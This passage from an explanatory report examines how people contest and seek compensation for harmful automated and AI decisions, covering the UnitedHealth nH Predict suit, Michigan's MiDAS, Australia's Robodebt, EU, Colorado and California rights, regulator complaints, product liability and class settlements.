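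Neither number is good evidence about nH Predict. The plaintiffs believe patients win 90 percent of appeals, but they give no source, and this is an overturn rate, not an error rate. Several of the named patients lost most of their own appeals. The 0.2 percent comes from an earlier KFF report on marketplace plans, which cover different people and whose denials mostly concern bills for care already given. Medicare Advantage members appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019 and a higher share in 2024. Those figures don't settle the matter either, because they count appeals to the insurer, while a patient whose insurer ends a nursing stay appeals to an outside reviewer.

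The allegation about incentives could be right even if both numbers are wrong. At the 2024 rates for prior authorization, a Medicare Advantage insurer that wrongly refused care would in most cases keep the money.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth says that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they review each case individually against Medicare's criteria without relying on the nH Predict software. Nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not deny it, use the software to plan for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay. So even on the company's account, the software's prediction can influence when a patient's coverage is considered for termination.

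A physician's involvement may also mean little if it is brief. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes a separate suit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second.

#### What an appeal involves for a patient in a nursing facility

Glennette Kell's case, as alleged in the complaint, shows how a patient can win an appeal and still lose out. After she fell, surgeons immobilized her leg with a metal frame, and her doctor prescribed about three months in a nursing facility, which she entered on August 30, 2023.

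- September 14: UnitedHealth told her that it would stop paying on September 16. She appealed to KePRO, the outside reviewer.
- September 26: UnitedHealth sent a second denial, covering the period after the first.
- September 27: KePRO ruled for her on the first denial.
- October 5: UnitedHealth told her again that it was ending coverage, and she appealed again.
- October 10: KePRO ruled against her, although she still could not walk. It confirmed this on October 24.

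She paid about $10,000 to stay. After another operation in November, her doctor again recommended a nursing facility, but she expected more denials and went home.

Her first appeal took 11 days from the end of coverage. At another plaintiff's facility, which charged about $372 a day, a wait that long would put roughly $4,100 at risk. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that the risk of having to pay for a longer stay discourages patients from appealing. Patients also have to decide quickly, because Medicare's rules require only two days' notice and a patient who wants a fast review must ask for it by noon on the day before coverage ends.

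Patients must decide whether to appeal before they see the full reasons for the decision. UnitedHealth Group notes that under Medicare's rules, only members who appeal receive a detailed explanation of why their coverage is ending, while everyone else gets a standard notice.

After Darlene Buckner's heart surgery, a hospital case worker filed an appeal for her, and it succeeded within a day. By then Buckner had already gone home, and she needed a new referral to enter a nursing facility. According to the complaint, her condition had deteriorated by the time she arrived four days later, and after another eight days she was back in hospital.

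#### Appeals as a barrier to the lawsuit

Medicare has five levels of appeal, and patients normally have to complete them before they can sue. A hospital executive quoted in the complaint said this can take two and a half years. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that the plaintiffs had not completed the appeals. The plaintiffs replied that they couldn't. They believe the company gives up or pays whenever a patient reaches the third level, a hearing before a judge, so nobody reaches the fifth. This would be a cheap way to avoid a ruling on the software, but the plaintiffs have not proved that UnitedHealth does it.

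In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that no plaintiff suing UnitedHealthcare had completed the appeals, but excused them because the patients had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, according to Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The insurer Humana, which faces a similar suit, argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that appeals cannot be futile when the people suing it have won some. That is true of an individual's benefits, but the reviewers can only restore one patient's coverage and cannot order an insurer to change how it uses software. If courts accept Humana's argument, patients' successful appeals will help to protect insurers' use of the software from legal challenge.

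Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain concern whether the company broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's purpose, the savings the company expected and how it assessed its staff. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding doesn't establish which of the two caused the increase, or how many of the extra denials were wrong. The judge did not decide whether the software makes coverage decisions.

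No court has yet ruled on the central allegation or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until December 31, 2026 to ask for that permission and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. The court began moving some of the deadlines again in September. Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull were suing in their own names in April 2024. By September 2026 their estates had replaced them, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

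### Michigan's MiDAS

Governments have used software in a similar way to demand money back. Michigan's false fraud accusations came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency switched on in October 2013. It compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with their employers' wage records, going back as far as six years, and flagged the differences.

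Some of those differences were not real. MiDAS could spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and drew benefits in March would then appear to have hidden earnings from March.

The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had deliberately given false information. People had ten days to answer. If they didn't, or if the software rejected their answers, it recorded a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, usually with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, so a person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

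The accused had 30 days to protest to the agency, and could then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state official who hears such disputes. Many did not see the notice until the deadline had passed. Michigan's free program to help people with unemployment appeals did not take fraud cases.

The agency later re-examined the cases, so the number of people who had committed no fraud is much clearer than the number who appealed in time. According to Robert Charette's 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the software alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and 85 percent of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Some of these people had still been overpaid by mistake, so the review did not cancel every debt.

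Appeals had missed a large share of the false findings. At the end of 2016, the agency reported on the first 22,427 cases it had re-examined, and it was reversing 93 percent of them. More than 20,000 false findings had therefore stood for over a year after the agency stopped letting the software decide alone.

People who did appeal could win, but a judge who cancelled one person's debt had no authority over anyone else's. The software kept producing findings at almost no cost, and when an appeal succeeded, the agency lost only a debt it had no right to collect. The penalties, including those from people who received no notice or gave up, went into a state fund that grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

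A group challenge got further. In April 2015, several claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court over the whole system. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings that year, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review the earlier ones. It repaid about $21 million. The separate case over compensation took several more years and ended in the $20 million settlement.

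### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made the same averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 it compared the income people had reported every two weeks while on benefits with the tax office's annual totals. Until then, staff had investigated a selection of mismatches and could ask employers for wage records. Under the new scheme, known as Robodebt, the agency left people to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't, the system divided their income evenly over the period and used the result to calculate a debt.

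For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job and correctly report no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. An unemployed person with that income would have received almost no benefit in 2016, so she would get a demand for roughly A$6,800, nearly everything she had been paid while out of work.

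To disprove the debt, a recipient needed payslips, sometimes from a job they had left years earlier with an employer that no longer existed. Some people confirmed their annual income online because the total was right, without realizing that the system would then average it. The agency could also take a person's tax refund to pay the debt.

She could ask the agency for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the agency and free at the first level. But few people seem to have fought to the end. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a class-action settlement in 2021. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so 88 percent had paid at least part of a debt that had no legal basis. This shows how rarely the right to object prevented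 payment, though it doesn't measure how many people appealed, since some of those who paid may also have done so.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal and its predecessor for decades, ruled in a tribunal appeal that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the agency had to prove the debt. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year. His reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone.

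The agency accepted the rulings in those cases and continued with the other cases. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions. First-level decisions were private, so other people with the same kind of debt, and their lawyers, could not read Carney's reasoning. Galanter's repeat players likewise concede cases that might set an unwelcome precedent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, criticized the agency for failing to act on the tribunal's rulings. It also found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

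Taking the question to court was nearly as difficult. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The agency recalculated the debt as zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken for a debt of more than A$2,700. After recalculation, she owed A$1.48. This time the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the court formally declared it so in November 2019.

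The agency stopped relying on averaging alone that same month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money to everyone, including people who had never objected, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

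## Legal rights to contest decisions made with AI

Most of the appeals open to people in Michigan and Australia were older than the software used to accuse them. Newer laws address automated decisions directly, and some require a company to disclose that it used software, explain the result and have a person review it. Nearly all of these laws still depend on the affected person to act. As of December 2026, only the oldest of the four main laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is working as intended. Colorado's and California's rights begin on January 1, 2027, and the right in the EU's AI Act depends on rules that lawmakers have postponed until December 2027.

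### The GDPR's Article 22

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a specific law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

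The company must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must answer a request within one month, though it can extend this deadline by two months, and it normally cannot charge a fee.

The word "solely" is the main limit, because a company can put an employee at the end of the process and say that the employee decided. Courts have restricted this practice. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the human involvement Uber described in cutting off drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. A union and a workers' data-rights group backed the drivers.

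The EU Court of Justice closed a related gap later that year in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

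In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used their data. Providing a formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

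The customer had already won in 2019, when an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained itself adequately. But the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough, so the customer had to sue again. Few people would spend more than five years on a dispute over a €10 phone contract, but anyone who now receives a better explanation does so because this customer persisted.

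### The AI Act's Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask an organization to explain a decision it based on the output of a "high-risk" system, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, lending and public benefits. People can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision. The Act sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. Article 85 gives people a separate right to complain to a regulator, but it does not guarantee a new decision either.

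The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has made it unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. It postpones most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, including the duty to tell people that they are subject to one, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. Formally, the right therefore began in August 2026. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so an employer that receives a request before December 2027 can plausibly reply that it does not yet have such a system.

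The amendment was part of a package that the Commission published in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but it replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that materially influences a decision about a person's job, home, education, loan or public benefits, among other things, even if a human makes the final decision. It largely exempts health insurers that are subject to federal health privacy law, so a patient whose insurer relies on a prediction to end nursing care would gain almost nothing from it.

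A company must give notice before using the software, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the company must send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days, without waiting for a request. The person can then ask the company to correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, must consider the evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

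How much this is worth depends on rules that the state attorney general must adopt by January 1. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and would reduce several of the costs of invoking. The company must:

- give specific reasons for the decision, and disclose any score behind it
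- put the decision on hold during the review "where possible"
- finish the review within 45 days, without using automated decision software to help
- pay for a notary if it wants one to confirm the person's identity.

The company would also have to prove that a review is not commercially reasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

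Two examples in the draft show how much the reviews could differ. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but the records omit that investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a store's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer can stop after checking that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, even if the customer thinks the cutoff is unreasonable.

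The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to a presumption that the software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and reached a consistent result. Agreement proves little, because a competent recruiter will often agree with competent software. But a rejected applicant cannot prove what the recruiter was thinking, and a presumption that the company can rebut puts the burden on the side that has the records. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations have asked for stronger rules.

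Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue. The legislature budgeted an extra $46,190 for the work, based on 0.4 of a full-time job. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can take it to court. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, which offers little to someone harmed by an ordinary mistake.

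Even that enforcement may not begin on time. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026 and that enforcement was still suspended in October. LawFuel reports that the suspension covers the new law too. xAI has up to 28 days after the state completes its rules to file a motion, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The final rules are expected only shortly before January 1, so companies will probably owe people these rights for a while before anyone can enforce them.

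### California and the federal government

The rules under California's consumer privacy law apply to fewer decisions. They cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently, the rules do not apply. They also leave out most small businesses.

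Where the rules apply, a company must warn people before or when it collects the data it plans to use. It must then let them either opt out of the software or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An opt-out can prevent a mistake instead of correcting it, but people have to choose before they know whether the software would hurt them. Job applicants may also worry that opting out will make them look difficult, although the rules prohibit retaliation.

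In 2024 the Biden administration told federal agencies to notify people whom certain AI systems had harmed and to offer human review. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced those instructions under President Trump. It kept the duty to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but dropped the separate duty to notify. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The instructions do not bind states, so they would not cover another state system like MiDAS.

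### The same questions for each right

The table assumes that Colorado keeps the relevant parts of its August draft. For federal agencies, it covers only what the White House instructions require, not the separate notices, deadlines and appeals that many benefit programs have.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado | California | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect? | Since 2018 | Formally since August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 | From January 1, 2027, but enforcement suspended | From January 1, 2027 | Since April 2026 |
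| Is the person told that software was used? | Yes, if it decided alone | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, if it substantially replaced a human | Not required |
| Does the person get reasons without asking? | Only general information | No | Yes, within 30 days | No | Not required |
| Is there a fee? | Normally no | Not specified | None for identity checks | Normally no | Depends on the program |
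| How long can an answer take? | One month, or three if extended | Not specified | 45 days | 45 days, or 90 if extended | Must be "timely" |
| Is the decision on hold meanwhile? | Not required | Not required | Where possible | Not required | Depends on the program |
| Who reviews it? | A person at the company | Nobody | A trained person at the company | A person at the company, unless it offers an opt-out | A person |
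| Can the reviewer reverse it? | Yes | No review | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program |
| Is use of the right published? | No | No | No | Only some request counts, from the largest companies | Not required |

Colorado's law best serves people who do not know that anything went wrong, because they receive an explanation without having to ask. But none of the four laws provides the kind of external review available to American patients or European social media users. Someone whose challenge the company rejects has to persuade a regulator to act or, where the law allows it, go to court.

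### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job early in 2027. Software ranks 87 applicants and the employer interviews the top ten, as in one of Colorado's examples. She should receive a notice within 30 days. If she gets a rejection without the notice, she cannot tell whether the employer used no software, decided that the software had not influenced the result, or ignored the law, so she does not know whether she has anything to complain about.

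If the notice arrives, she can ask for her data and score, and then for a human review. The company may take up to 45 days to answer each request. If it uses all the time allowed, it would finish the review 120 days after rejecting her, and by then it will probably have hired someone. To put the decision on hold, the company would have to keep the job open, which it can easily say is impossible.

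She also has little to gain. Suppose the job is worth $11,000 more to her than her next-best option, and a successful review would make her one of 11 equally matched candidates for interview. A place among them would be worth $1,000 to her. If she has a 5 percent chance of winning the review, asking for one is worth $50, which is little pay for an afternoon of paperwork. The employer could also argue that reviewing 77 rejected applications by hand is not commercially reasonable.

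Her challenge is most likely to succeed if the software made a factual mistake. If it missed three years of her experience, she can have the record corrected and the ranking redone. If she thinks it undervalued the experience it did count, she would want to know how it treated the other 86 applicants. Colorado's draft lets an employer publish the range of scores but does not require it.

An applicant in Los Angeles may not even have a right to appeal. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California does not require companies to offer an opt-out or an appeal if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer first decides whether its tool meets these conditions. To dispute that decision, the applicant would need to show that the tool discriminates, which she cannot do from her own rejection alone.

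A rejected job applicant in Berlin can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if software alone rejected her, or if the recruiter relied heavily enough on its ranking. She has no general right to see how other applicants fared. In *Meister* (C-415/10), decided in 2012, a rejected software developer suspected discrimination and wanted to know whom the company had hired instead. The EU Court of Justice held that the developer was not entitled to the information, but that a judge could treat the company's complete refusal to provide it as one sign of discrimination.

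### How often people use these rights

No EU-wide figure exists for how many people have contested an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because companies do not have to report it. Few disputes are publicly visible. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) covers just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and other official documents from the law's first four years and the period before it. These cases all reached an authority, so they do not show how often companies change a decision when someone objects to them directly.

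Colorado's August draft requires companies to record every human review and whether the reviewer overrode the decision. But the attorney general's annual report, due from 2028, only has to count lawsuits and the times companies were given a chance to fix violations. A company could reject every request for review without affecting those numbers. Adding notices, requests and reversals to the report would cost little and would show both the invocation rate and the overturn rate.

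### The case for a right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) makes the fullest argument for these rights. It argues that Americans should be able to contest significant AI decisions, as Europeans can, and that this right should accompany regulation of the systems themselves. Urban also co-wrote the study of copyright notices and later chaired the board of the agency that wrote California's rules.

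Part of the argument for letting people contest decisions is that it respects their dignity by treating them as participants rather than only as data. Contesting also corrects errors, because the affected person often has information the system lacks, as the cleared tenant did. And people have more reason to accept an institution's power over them if it has to listen to them and justify its decisions.

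The argument that a right to contest decisions corrects errors weakens quickly if few people object, as in the example of the health insurer. The argument from dignity is weakened less, because the right has some value even to people who do not use it, provided that they could. An appeal procedure can also give a company undeserved legitimacy, because the company may cite it as proof of fairness when almost nobody can use it.

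Kaminski and Urban also separate laws that only provide a procedure from those that define a correct decision. Article 22 mostly provides a procedure. A tenant can prove that a record is wrong, but there is no agreed standard for how much a recruiter should value three years of experience, so an honest reviewer may have no grounds for changing a hiring decision.

Individual rights are also weak against wrongs that are visible only across many decisions. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 equally qualified women, and passes 100 of the men but only 70 of the women. If it had treated them alike, 30 more women would have passed. Each of the 430 rejected women therefore has about a 7 percent chance of having been rejected because of the bias, and a reviewer who looks at her file will usually find the rejection defensible.

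Complaints would not expose the problem either. If 5 percent of rejected applicants of each sex objected, the employer would hear from about 20 men and 21 or 22 women. But anyone with all 1,000 results could find the gap in minutes. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, and it fails US regulators' rule of thumb that one group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of another's.

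An audit of the totals could in turn miss the cleared tenant, whose problem was one bad record in a system that might be accurate on average. This is a good reason to have both kinds of protection, as Kaminski and Urban recommend. Colorado moved the other way with its 2026 law, which eliminated the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that the law also removed mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the 430 women would have to suspect a problem before they could use it.

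## Complaints and compensation for harm caused by AI

Winning an appeal does not repay what a person lost while the wrong decision stood, and some harms, such as a self-driving car crash, involve no decision that anyone could contest. Someone harmed by AI can complain to a regulator, sue the company responsible, or claim a share of a compensation fund. A complaint costs little but usually brings no compensation. A lawsuit can bring full compensation, but often only a large loss justifies the expense. Claim rates for funds vary widely. In a typical American consumer settlement, fewer than one in ten eligible people claim, while rightsholders claimed 91 percent of the books covered by a settlement with Anthropic.

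### Complaining to a regulator

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. Steptoe points out that complainants don't need to show a personal interest. A charity with evidence of a biased hiring tool could complain even if none of the rejected applicants suspected bias.

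The complainant gets little in return. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must consider complaints in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to decide the case or obtain compensation. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a data-protection authority to tell the complainant the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months, and lets the complainant go to court if it doesn't.

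Article 85 is too new to have a record, so complaints about personal data are the nearest guide. EU authorities receive more than 100,000 of them a year, about one for every 4,500 people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*, which summarizes a 2024 Commission report. The median time to close a complaint ranged from 1 to 12 months, depending on the authority. Austria's authority has six months to decide, but the campaign group noyb says in *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* that three years is not unusual, even for a complaint about an illegal cookie banner.

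Authorities imposed a fine in 1.3 percent of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), with national rates ranging from 0.03 percent in the Netherlands to 6.84 percent in Slovakia. These rates don't measure how often complainants succeed, because the total includes investigations that authorities opened themselves, and many complainants want a copy of their data or a correction rather than a fine, which goes to the state.

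Fines matter more for people other than the complainant, because a company that expects no fine has little reason to change. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that 83 percent of cross-border complaints to Ireland's regulator ended in "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe. Such a settlement may give one person their data while the company keeps refusing others. The regulator supervises many of the largest technology companies. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority and finished four large inquiries, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

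Much of the enforcement that does happen comes from specialists. noyb, which has about 20 staff, says its cases produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines imposed from 2018 to 2023. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 460 pending cases. One of its 2025 complaints concerns ChatGPT, which falsely described a man as the murderer of his children. The man had noyb's help against OpenAI, but noyb filed only 21 new complaints that year and chooses cases that affect many people and are likely to succeed.

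Two recent changes help complainants. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, overruled a Belgian decision to dismiss a complaint on the grounds that noyb was clearly the driving force behind it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026). From April 2027, a new regulation will normally give authorities 12 or 15 months to deal with cross-border cases, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. It will also require them to issue a decision in every case, according to EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, which otherwise criticizes the regulation for giving complainants few safeguards.

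### Suing the company

Suppose an AI-controlled heating system switches itself off during a frost, and burst pipes do €6,000 of damage to a house. Under ordinary fault law, the owner has to show what the developer did wrong and that the pipes would otherwise have survived, but the developer has the test results and logs. An expert may be unable to reproduce the failure because an update has since changed the software. The firm that sold the system may also blame the firm that supplied the AI model. The legal publisher Chambers notes that manufacturers' greater knowledge has long hindered claims over sophisticated technology.

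In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People can still bring claims under contract law or national fault rules, as LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) explains, but without the disclosure and presumption rules the directive would have added.

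The revised Product Liability Directive survived. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but the Directive makes each company share the work. Once a claimant has shown the court that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and the court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

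- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

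The homeowner should benefit, because heating that turns itself off in a frost looks like an obvious malfunction and burst pipes are a typical result. The owner may therefore not need a software expert. A person who blames a chatbot for a psychological illness would find it harder to show that the chatbot caused it, since such illnesses can have many causes.

The right to disclosure applies only to someone already claiming compensation in court, although some countries have their own rules for obtaining evidence earlier. Suppose each side spends €10,000 on the case and the loser pays both bills, as is common in Europe. The owner would then risk €20,000 to win €6,000, so suing makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 77 percent. The threshold is 50 percent for a €20,000 loss and 9 percent for a €200,000 injury. The presumptions improve the odds of winning, which will probably help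 people with medium-sized losses most. Many people with small losses will still not sue, and badly injured people often had reason to sue already.

The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A rejected job applicant or a worker whom software wrongly accuses of fraud would have to rely on other laws. Companies can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems because their failures often surprise their makers.

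Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That helps people who recognize a harm late, but the right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

A group can share the cost of suing. Austria and Ireland have approved noyb to bring collective actions on behalf of consumers in any EU country, and it is preparing its first potential case, against the credit agency CRIF. But winning compensation for a group does not guarantee that each member receives it.

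### Claiming a share of a settlement

In the United States, a few people can sue on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. Most of these class actions that succeed end in a settlement, and class members often have to file a claim to be paid. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) analyzed 149 cases, using records that the agency ordered seven large settlement administrators to provide on their biggest consumer cases, mostly from 2013 to 2015. In the median settlement that required a claim, 9 percent of the people who received a notice filed a claim. The average, weighted by the number of notices, was 4 percent.

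Claims rates varied with how people heard of the settlement, averaging about 10 percent for mailed packets with a claim form, 6 percent for postcards and 3 percent for email. Postcards with a detachable claim form did about as well as the packets. Notices that announced a payment prominently in plain English also had higher claims rates. These are correlations, and companies that can mail a packet may simply know their customers better.

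The staff found no link between claims rates and the length of the form, the documents required or the size of the payment. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that claims rates fell by nearly 90 percent when people had to supply documents, according to JD Supra, so it remains unclear whether asking for documents deters claims. The result for payment size seems to contradict the idea that people weigh the money against the effort of claiming it, but half of the settlements offered a median payment of less than $69, and many people never made that comparison. In an online experiment, only 40.5 percent of those who saw a settlement email understood what they had to do to get the money. Mentioning the lawsuit in the subject line helped people understand the email but made them less willing to open it.

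#### The authors and Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. A judge ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use but the piracy was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3 percent, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

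The settlement administrator made an unusual effort to find people. It collected contact details from sources including writers' organizations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and Amazon. It sent notices to 594,945 potential class members and apparently reached 506,194, who together were linked to 99.5 percent of the books. The payment of about $3,000 per book was also large enough to make some paperwork worthwhile.

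The claims rate is high partly because one claim was enough for a whole book. If a publisher filed, the author would be paid without filing, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). An Anthropic lawyer said that more than 91 percent "of authors and publishers" had claimed (Fortune, 2026), but the court counted books. Friedman's *High claim rate in Anthropic lawsuit* counts 119,876 claims. That is about 24 for every 100 people the notices reached, some of whom may have had no rights to claim.

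Large rightsholders seem to have contributed much to the number of books claimed. On March 19, eleven days before the deadline, there were 99,450 claims for 264,809 books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Later claims averaged nearly nine books each, compared with fewer than three before, which suggests that publishers with long lists filed late. The Authors Guild also credits its own reminder campaign.

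Anthropic had nothing to gain when rightsholders failed to file claims, because the money for unclaimed books goes to the rightsholders of claimed ones. If claims had stopped at the March total, the payment for each claimed book would have been about $4,876 instead of roughly $3,000. By contrast, a defendant that pays only those who claim saves money whenever an eligible person misses the notice.

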